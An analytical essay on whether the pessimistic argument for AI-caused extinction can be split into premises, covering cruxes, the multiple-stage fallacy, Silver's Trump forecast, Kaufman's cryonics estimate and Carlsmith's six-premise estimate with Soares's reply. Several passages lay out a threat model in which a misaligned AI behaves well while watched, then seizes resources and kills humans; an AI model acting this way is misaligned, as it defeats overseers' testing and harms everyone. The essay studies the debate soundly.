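# Can the case for near-certain AI doom be split into separate premises?

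## The pessimistic case, its premises and what a crux is

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do what its makers intend, a problem called alignment. Its best-known writers hold that AI far beyond human ability will very probably kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. Many people ask for this argument in steps, so they can check each one, assign it a probability, or find the one they reject. The MIRI writers have often answered that a list of steps misrepresents their reasons, which are interconnected. This dispute is more about the form of the argument than about AI itself. It dates back to a 2016 essay on election forecasting and is still going on.

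Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join the institute and is now its president. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rob Bensinger, whom MIRI's *Team* page lists under communications, has written or co-written several shorter statements of the same view.

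The pessimistic case is as follows. An AI that can carry out long and difficult projects must pursue a goal, meaning only that it keeps steering toward an outcome when things get in its way. Developers do not know how to choose reliably which outcome a trained system will steer toward. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so an AI much more capable than people, with a goal its makers did not intend, would take control, and people would die as obstacles or as a side effect. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but they could not do so here because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive.

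MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for each part. MIRI expects any system that can finish long projects to be both flexible and persistent, like the top chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it but never stops trying to win. On goals, the essay compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. On testing, the essay argues that an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has such a chance. It compares watching the weaker AI to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while they know you are looking, to see whether they would abuse it.

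MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in soon and aggressively. Soares said on a podcast in autumn 2026 that it was more likely than not that humanity does not have another decade, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He also said he does not think the outcome inevitable. The two estimates are compatible because the first assumes that governments fail to act and the second is about the next decade. Soares compared his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

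### Why people split the case

A reader can test the pessimistic case by listing the premises its conclusion depends on and checking each one. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* found five premises in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length for three of them: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. The reviewer thinks they barely argue for the other two, which are that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

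Separating the premises helped the reviewer locate the disagreement. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could kill us but is unsure whether developers could shape what it wants. The reviewer places most of the intelligent disagreement at the unargued premise about long-term goals, because many people are picturing a much better ChatGPT rather than an agent with its own plans. Other readers count the premises differently, and Kraus (2025) reduces them to three in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

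Splitting the case into premises also shows where people disagree, even when they are on the same side. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, grants that machines could surpass the best humans but disputes the step from there to extinction. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed. Kaveh concludes that the physical world is unlike chess, where the stronger player always finds a way to win. Kaveh and the reviewer in The Argument both have doubts about the case, but the premise Kaveh finds weakest is the one the reviewer found strongest.

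The last use of splitting the case into premises is to estimate its probability. Few people have any feel for the chance that AI ends humanity, but they may have one for smaller questions, and they can then combine the answers. Yudkowsky has objected to this since the 2016 essay, where he used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look unlikely by listing stages and multiplying middling probabilities.

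### Looking for a crux

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind on the main question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux for finding a crux that two people share. The technique comes from the pessimists' circle. CFAR names Anna Salamon as one of the people who developed it, and she sits on the board of MIRI.

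In CFAR's example, one person believes that middle school students should wear uniforms (call this claim A) and another believes they should not. They look for a second claim, B, on which they also disagree, such that the supporter would give up A if B turned out to be false and the opponent would accept A if B turned out to be true. B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. After finding B, the two still disagree about uniforms, but they agree about what would settle the question. Ideally, B is also easier than A to look up or test.

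To find a shared crux, the two people first define their terms and narrow the question to a specific case. Each lists their cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. When they find a candidate, each imagines it settled the other way and checks whether they would really change their mind. If B is still too abstract, they repeat the process from B to look for a C.

The method works only if a suitable B exists, and CFAR does not promise that one does. Its essay calls the search for cruxes the weakest part of the method, and Sabien describes the ideas as preliminary in *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook. For some people and some topics, a position quickly starts to feel impossible to break down. In other cases each person has "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Such a person can give up three of the eight without changing their mind.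 If asked about each belief in turn, they will truthfully say that giving it up would not change their mind, which can look a lot like evasion to the person asking.

### Chains, separate dangers and a common source

How the items on a list support the conclusion determines whether any one of them can be a crux. For example, a mechanic might tell the owner of an old car that it will not reach the coast.

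The mechanic may be reasoning that the radiator leaks, that a leaking radiator will make the engine overheat on the mountain road, and that no garage up there will be open. This argument needs all three premises. If the owner shows that the radiator is sound, the argument fails, although the car could still break down for some other reason. If the mechanic has no other grounds for expecting a breakdown, each premise is a crux.

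Or the mechanic may have found three separate faults: a dying battery, water in the fuel, and brakes that are about to seize. Any one of these would stop the car. If the battery turns out to be new, the other two faults would still stop it, so the forecast of a breakdown may hardly change. No single fault is a crux here, and the owner has to deal with all three.

Now suppose the mechanic has not looked at the battery, the fuel or the brakes, but believes that the car spent a week under flood water, which ruins exactly those parts. The list is the same. If the battery turns out to be sound, the reason matters. If a previous owner replaced it last month, the mechanic has as much reason as before to believe in the flood and to worry about the fuel and the brakes. If it is the original battery, perhaps there was no flood, and the mechanic should become less sure that the fuel and the brakes are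 ruined, even without inspecting them. The crux is the flood, so showing that the battery is sound won't ease the mechanic's other worries unless it is also evidence against the flood.

Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, distinguish serial arguments, in which one reason supports the next, from linked arguments, whose premises support the conclusion only together, and convergent arguments, whose premises each support it separately. The car's chain is part serial and part linked. Its separate faults are an extreme form of convergence because each is enough on its own, which convergent reasons need not be. The flood example doesn't fit any of these types well.

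These labels are also hard to apply. The usual tests measure how much weaker an argument gets when a premise is removed, so, as Yu and Zenker point out, the analyst must judge the argument's strength before knowing its structure. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, thinks there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given argument is linked or convergent. Even when premises clearly work together, refuting one does not always defeat the argument, because the arguer can sometimes easily rescue it, as Hitchcock (2015) notes in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*. I therefore don't expect a diagram to settle a disagreement about AI, because two people who disagree about how strong the reasons are will probably also disagree about how they fit together.

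In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger gives ten reasons and says that not all of them have to be true for catastrophe to be likely, so his argument is not a simple chain. He also quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Yudkowsky. According to Rabuck, Patel thought extinction required a chain of events, so that breaking any link would save humanity, while Yudkowsky thought *survival* required one. Each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Bensinger concedes that this does not prove much by itself, since NASA's rocket launches mostly succeed even though many things have to go right at once.

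### Multiplying probabilities

The rule for the probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B in a world where A is true. Suppose a car's radiator has a 50% chance of leaking on a trip, and the engine overheats 90% of the time with a leak and 2% of the time without one. The chance of a leak followed by overheating is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. An owner who correctly estimates the two events separately will put the leak at 50% and overheating at 46%, but multiplying these gives 23%, about half the right answer. The 46% is too low for this calculation because it includes trips with a sound radiator. Multiplying separate estimates works only when A makes no difference to the chance of B.

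A common factor can make the error much larger. Suppose the flood has a 50% chance of happening, and that it would ruin the battery, the fuel and the brakes, while without it all three would be fine. Each fault then has a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 12.5% for all three together, but the true figure is 50%. The chance of at least one fault is also 50%, whereas it would be 87.5% if the three faults were unrelated. A common factor therefore strengthens the argument that many things will go wrong together, but weakens the argument that, with so many dangers, at least one is bound to strike. A pessimist can't consistently assume a common factor for the first argument and unrelated dangers for the second when both use the same list.

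It also means that the forecast depends heavily on the common factor. In a conversation that Bensinger reproduces, Aryeh Englander argued to Yudkowsky that to be nearly certain of disaster, you have to be nearly certain that your model is right and the more hopeful ones are wrong. Yudkowsky answered that people with hopeful models exist in every world, including the doomed ones, so deferring to them would make it impossible ever to notice doom. He added that uncertainty alone doesn't make a good outcome likely, just as not knowing the winning number doesn't give a lottery ticket even odds. The lottery comparison is a good reply to someone who is merely unsure. It is a weaker reply to Englander, because he was talking about rival models that predict survival for their own reasons, and a forecaster has to give those models some weight.

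The exchanges between the MIRI writers and their critics raise three questions. The first is whether splitting the case distorts it, as it would if critics were treating the effects of a single cause as unrelated problems. The second is whether the pessimists avoid splitting it themselves. *The Problem* says "We can decompose the problem into two parts", which are whether a misaligned AI would be motivated to wipe us out and whether it would be able to. The third is whether anyone can test the case if it has to stay whole. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". A pessimist who has a new explanation for every piece of contrary evidence may still be right, but critics are entitled to ask what we would expect to see if the case were false.

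## Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages, from a 2016 election forecast

In an August 2015 article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Nate Silver, the American forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an online reference site, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump no more than a 50% chance at each stage. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

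By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's method gave 25%, because two stages remained at 50% each. Yudkowsky wrote about this gap in a Facebook essay that month. He granted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August, since Trump surprised a lot of people. But he objected to the 25%, which implied that even after surviving four stages, Trump would have no better than an even chance at each of the last two.

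The 74% doesn't measure Silver's mistake exactly, because traders in March knew how well Trump and his rivals had done, while Silver in August had to average over every way Trump might get that far, including those where he barely made it. But there was also reason to expect the later stages to get easier, since early success would both show that Trump was stronger than he had looked and improve his chances. By January 2016, Trump had lasted long enough that the party's nomination rules favored him, according to *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the Princeton Election Consortium's site.

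Silver had already departed from his own calculation by early January, before Iowa voted. Fortune (2016) reported that he was giving Trump 12 or 13%, whereas multiplying four remaining stages at 50% each would have given about 6%. In May he wrote that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He thought that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", in a passage quoted by a MetaFilter user in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). So Silver agreed that he had been wrong by a factor of five or more, but still thought that a careful forecaster would have bet against Trump.

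### Three ways to get too low a number

Yudkowsky had earlier called the problem the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Yudkowsky thought people who had learned to avoid this mistake were easily impressed by a long multiplication, because they know that every added condition lowers a probability. He named three errors.

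One mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the radiator example. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already won the earlier stages. Knowing to use conditional probabilities only partly protects against this, because people seem to change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see it happen. A forecaster can write "suppose Trump wins New Hampshire" and keep almost the same opinion of him, which is much harder to do after watching him win there.

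Another error is to ignore other routes to the same event. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that the event happens *through all of them*, so if it can also happen without one of them, the true chance is higher. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. The Arbital entry does give a small example, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight left for the sixth.

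The last error comes from people's preference for middling numbers. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%, and a skeptic who wants a low answer has a reason to list more stages. The remedy is to give high numbers where they are deserved, but this can feel reckless. Yudkowsky split the market's 74% into roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market to back them up, he said, such figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know that things people call 90% certain often happen less than nine times in ten. But anyone who refuses to write numbers like these can push the probability of almost anything toward zero by adding stages. (A long list of separate dangers invites the mirror-image error, with a total that is too high.)

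Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this style of reasoning, and said he never had. The Arbital entry quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". The three errors he identified don't justify going that far, since a forecaster can correct them by estimating each later stage conditional on the earlier ones, adding the missing routes and allowing high probabilities. It is harder to say whether people can do this well enough in practice.

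### Five claims that depend on one model

The flooded car was an extreme case of the first error, because the flood determined every fault. For a milder case with invented numbers, suppose a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and all five depend on a model M, such as a theory of how some technology behaves. Each claim has a 95% chance of being true if M is right and a 30% chance if M is wrong. Once we know whether M is right, learning whether one claim is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The forecaster gives M a 50% chance of being right.

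Taken alone, each claim has a probability of

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%.

A forecaster who multiplies five of these gets 9.5%. The right calculation works out the chance of all five with M and without it, and then averages the two:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.30⁵ = 39%.

The first answer is about a quarter of the second because each true claim is evidence for M, which makes the next claim more likely to be true.

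| Claims already found true | Chance that M is right | Chance that the next claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 62.5% |
| One | 76% | 79% |
| Two | 91% | 89% |
| Three | 97% | 93% |
| Four | 99% | 94% |

Multiplying the last column gives 39% again, so the multiplication rule works if the forecaster uses these numbers. But they are hard to reach by intuition. A forecaster who starts out undecided about M has to assign 94% to the fifth claim, although the probability of that claim on its own is 62.5%.

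Now suppose that the first claim turns out to be false. That had a 5% chance if M is right and a 70% chance if M is wrong, so the probability of M falls from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70) = 7%.

The probability of each of the other four claims falls from 62.5% to 34%, though nobody has examined those claims. The probability that all four are true falls from 41% to 6%.

So the shared support that raised the joint forecast also makes the other claims less likely when one fails. Someone who believes in M might answer that the failed claim was never a good test of it. If M made each claim only 70% likely, rather than 95%, one refutation would leave M at 30% instead of 7%, but the chance of all five being true would have started below 9%. The believer can't use 95% to get a high forecast and then switch to 70% when a claim is refuted.

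Even someone certain of the common model, M, would give the five claims only a 77% chance of all being true. To reach 90%, that person would have to put each claim at about 98%.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's example of an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman (2011) wrote *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* while deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for it. People he knew from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, guessed that it had a 1 in 2 chance of working, and another acquaintance guessed less than one in a million, but none of them gave reasons. Kaufman thought certain revival would be worth about $10,000 a year to him, so the price was justified only if the chance of revival was at least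 1 in 33. He then listed about thirty ways the plan could fail and gave each a probability. For example, his relatives might refuse to let anyone freeze him, the company might go bankrupt, or nobody might ever learn to read a frozen brain.

In a later exercise, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman and five other people answered 24 such questions, each settling on an answer before hearing the others. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65% down to 1 in 1,500, with Kaufman's the lowest. The person at 65% must have given the average step about a 98% chance of going well, so multiplying many steps does not always produce a tiny estimate.

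The list also showed where the six disagreed most, which a bare guess of one in a million would not have done. They put the chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything that matters at anywhere from 0% to 95%, the highest being Kaufman's. Kaufman had been more hopeful until he read a neuroscientist's comment that freezing irretrievably destroys parts of the connections between brain cells. Without this question, his estimated chance of success rises from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 75, which is still too low for him to sign up.

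Yudkowsky had objected to this version too, calling it a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He said he could make cryonics look almost certain to succeed by lumping the failures into one or two categories and listing the paths to success in fine detail. Another commenter replied that it would be better to unpack both sides than neither.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered the newer charges. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. For example, his figure for the company's bankruptcy was the chance that it would fail given that society had not collapsed. He left out other routes to revival because he thought only one was likely. He gave reviving the body itself, instead of running a copy of the brain on a computer, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He admitted that the first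 version had too many catch-all "other" categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and said he had since fixed this. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before doing the calculation.

This is a good defense against most of what Yudkowsky alleged. Kaufman did concede that it is really hard to imagine several surprises and then reason as if they had happened, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed how this difficulty might affect Kaufman's estimate. On Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If this happened anyway, there would probably be some explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody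 develops the technology for revival. To get the later steps right, Kaufman would have had to think of explanations like this and adjust about thirty numbers for them.

Kaufman also defended the method in general, saying that it makes people think through the steps and helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go too smoothly. He gave the example of the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. He said such estimates do much better than a single guess at the final rate. But a business that already has customers can measure what share of those who opened an account went on to buy, and that share is a conditional probability. Nobody can count frozen people who reached the revival stage, so the success of funnels is only weak evidence for using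 stages on cryonics or AI.

### The word "fallacy"

Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's essay objected to the name. One asked whether the fallacy was analyzing an event in stages at all or making the mistakes Yudkowsky listed. A critic can use the name to imply that any list of stages is wrong without finding an error in it. The commenters thought Yudkowsky had done this to Kaufman. The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so a wrong answer must come from the numbers a forecaster puts into it or from leaving out other routes to the event.

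Another commenter passed on a remark by an unnamed forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a research program that measured how well volunteers predicted world events. The forecaster said that the top forecasters used stages "all the time" and that nobody thought the practice inaccurate. The remark is second-hand and includes no comparison between forecasts made with stages and without them. It still counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method, since people with good records apparently used it.

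One critic of the essay worried more about overconfidence in badly thought-out models than about excessive caution. Others replied that the fallacy also leads to overconfidence, because 2% is a very confident forecast that something will not happen. Both are partly right, since cautious estimates for each stage multiply into a confident forecast that the whole sequence will not happen.

Later writers in the same circles have mostly kept the multiplication rule and blamed forecasters for not properly conditioning each stage on the earlier ones. They argue that routes left out of the stages usually matter less than they seem to, and that the main problem is underestimating how strongly the stages are correlated. A skeptic often lists the stages to answer someone who expects all of them to happen. If the first three do happen, the skeptic should give more weight to that person's forecast for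 the fourth, even without understanding the reasons behind it. People find this difficult because they can't easily reason from a model they don't hold.

An exchange about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares centered on this point. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. The blogger estimated a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it could then defeat humanity. The blogger denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because each number was explicitly conditional on the earlier ones. The blogger also argued that Trump's stages were different, since a candidate who passes the first three will very likely pass the rest.

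Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that saying "this is conditional" does not make the numbers right. He especially objected to the blogger's appeal to an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general sense of how uncertain such things are. As a parody, Harms gave humanity a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving each of a hundred years, and got a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. He also named routes to disaster missing from the five stages, such as people gradually losing control to AI without a takeover. The blogger had counted one other route, deliberate misuse, separately at 8%.

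The blogger's numbers do look vulnerable to the objection about conditioning. They include a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns the AI and, if it doesn't, another 70% chance that better methods do. But a world where ordinary training has failed is probably one where alignment is harder than the blogger expected. If better methods have only a 40% chance of working in that world, and the chance of a shutdown is also 40% instead of 60%, the estimate triples to about 8%. That is still much closer to the original 2.6% than to MIRI's 90%, so poor conditioning explains at most part of the gap. The two sides still disagree about how hard alignment is. Soares had already raised the same objection to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk.

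### Experiments on splitting a judgment

Psychologists have studied how people's probabilities change when someone splits up the question. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If s stands for support, the person judges the probability of A rather than B as

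s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A detailed description usually gets more support than a vague one, because the details remind people of possibilities or make them more vivid. Suppose four outcomes each get a support of 1 when named. A person judging one of them compares it with "something else", which might get a support of only 2 even though it covers the other three outcomes. The person then gives the named outcome a probability of 1/3. If they judge each of the four this way, the four probabilities add up to 133%.

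People's actual totals follow this pattern. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people at Stanford University that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. The participants judged the chance of each major separately, and only 7 gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less.

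Expertise does not remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from doctors with the short list and 16% from those with the long one. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, staff of large international accounting firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when the researchers split it into four equivalent parts.

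These findings fit Yudkowsky's complaint about cryonics, since Kaufman had listed the failures in detail and left success as a single path. A list of thirty failures will probably raise people's estimate of the total chance of failure. But the experiments don't show that the longer list gives the worse answer. Doctors who forgot about appendicitis needed reminding, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories as a cure for overconfidence. However, another of their experiments suggests that estimates can be too high when outcomes are judged separately. Each of 52 physicians judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack, from death in hospital to more than ten years of life. The average estimates added up to 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

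Medical students who judged only the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay gave an average of 78%, and those who judged only his chance of dying during it gave an average of 21%, for a total close to 100%. A single stage in a forecast also has two outcomes, passing and failing, so support theory gives no reason to expect a bias merely from asking whether Trump would pass a stage. The risk of bias comes from describing one outcome in much more detail than the other.

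Testing whether splitting makes answers more accurate requires questions with known answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement at the University of Oregon. They randomly assigned people to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate parts of it, which the researchers then multiplied together. Six of the quantities were very large numbers that people were unsure about, such as the world's yearly wheat harvest in bushels. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six. Direct guesses at the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while estimates from parts were wrong by a factor of less than 2. The median improvement over all six quantities was about twentyfold.

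For small numbers, splitting made the estimates worse in three cases out of four. People who directly guessed the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 5, while those who estimated it from parts were wrong by a factor of 47. One part was the US population, which many people did not know well. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting has more limited value than earlier research had suggested.

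All ten questions were about quantities rather than the chance of a single event. An AI forecast is uncertain, like the questions where splitting helped, but its answer is a probability rather than a seven-digit number. MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions for success are easier to apply to AI forecasts. The parts must be easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts must not all be in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. Yudkowsky in effect objects that the errors in a list of stages are all in the same direction. If Trump's real chance at each of Silver's six stages had been 75%, estimating 50% for each would have made the final forecast about eleven times too low.

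## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk and the reply from Soares

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of AI risk is a good test of Yudkowsky's objection, because Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy and multiplied six probabilities anyway. He was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares both commented on earlier versions. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. It need not kill everyone, so Carlsmith's question is a little broader than MIRI's.

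The estimate is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. He gave six premises, each with its probability if the earlier ones are true:

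1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
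6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. He also called the number unstable. It ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't say which premises he had revised.

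Carlsmith's reasons for doubting each premise were mostly about AI and institutions. He thought the second might fail because collections of specialized tools could do much of the work that seems to need a planning agent. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be to achieve. He put the fourth at 65% because somebody will probably deploy an unsafe system if the safe version is much harder to build and the incentives are strong, though smaller accidents might frighten people into acting first. The fifth is a much stronger claim than the fourth, since a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas.

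Carlsmith said he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises was false. Each premise is therefore close to being a crux for him, as the premises in such a list should be.

### What Carlsmith did about the fallacy

Carlsmith listed three possible biases in his method, which closely match Yudkowsky's three errors. Carlsmith replied that some events do require many things to happen, and that people who guess at the conclusion directly can miss this.

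As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to aligned ones being much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and 20% to the misaligned ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. The three-premise version covers every scenario in the longer one and a few more, so its probability should be at least as high. It is slightly lower, 4.6% against 5.1%, but the estimates are too rough for this difference to matter.

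The agreement between the two versions is only weak evidence that the number of premises had no effect. Carlsmith had tried to make his probabilities consistent, and he admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better check would have been to ask people who had never seen the long version to assign probabilities in the short one.

He also said that he had tried to allow for some general doubts by "hazily" working them into the premises. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI with already worried about it. He did not mention that applying a general doubt to every premise can lower the total too much. If a doubt about the whole story lowers the probability of each of six premises by a tenth, it lowers the total by nearly half. A forecaster who wants to discount the story by a tenth should do that once,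 at the end.

### Soares's figures and his objection

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5%, but thought 5% was much too low an estimate. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that AI takes longer than he expects. Even 77% seemed a bit low to him, partly because catastrophe could come in ways that don't quite satisfy the three premises.

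His objection to the method starts from what happens when people try to look reasonably uncertain. If they give about 50% to each of n steps, the answer will be about

(1/2)ⁿ.

A 50% probability at each step gives 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, for six steps and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, "strikingly close" to their geometric mean. Soares worried that the report's numbers were mostly a product of the fallacy.

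But Carlsmith's numbers don't follow this pattern. If he had been leaning toward 50% at every step, the three-premise version should have produced an estimate about eight times higher than the six-premise one. The two estimates were about the same because he gave the premises an average probability of about 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one. He may have had to choose these numbers to keep the two versions consistent, so they don't prove that 5% was right. They do mean that the closeness to the geometric mean is probably a coincidence.

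Soares had a better argument about the later steps. If someone names a series of events in advance and the first two happen, the rest should look much more likely than before. He thought the conditional probabilities of the later steps should become so high that splitting those steps further could hardly lower the overall probability, much as in the five-claim example.

Soares then turned to Carlsmith's attempt to restate the argument as a list of ways things could go well. On that list, humanity survives if *any* premise of the original argument fails. Someone who gives each item 50% will get a survival chance of 7 in 8 from three items and 63 in 64 from six. This is the same calculation that puts the chance of doom at 1 in 8 and 1 in 64. Carlsmith agreed that he had meant the positive version to address a different problem, that people may think it virtuous to put a low probability on any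 claim.

Soares wanted a version in which *survival* needs several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. The estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival has to meet the conditions. Someone who gives every step 50% will find survival 87.5% likely from a three-step story of catastrophe, but 12.5% likely from a three-step story of survival. These estimates can't both be right, so anyone who has written only one of the stories should try the other.

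### Carlsmith's answers

Carlsmith, replying in the margins of Soares's comments, did not think the choice between the two stories was arbitrary. He thought an argument has a certain amount of "true conjunctiveness", and that whoever states the argument should show exactly that amount. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction does require several unlikely events, so it remains improbable even if someone calls multiplying their probabilities a fallacy.

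He thought the AI argument had at least two separate parts, because somebody has to build the AI and everybody then has to die as a result. He thought three premises were roughly the minimum, because people can reasonably be uncertain about when AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and whether humanity will fail to cope, and these uncertainties are largely unrelated. He therefore rejected the suggestion that he had added unnecessary premises to lower the probability. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but maintained that survival, rather than doom, required many things to go right.

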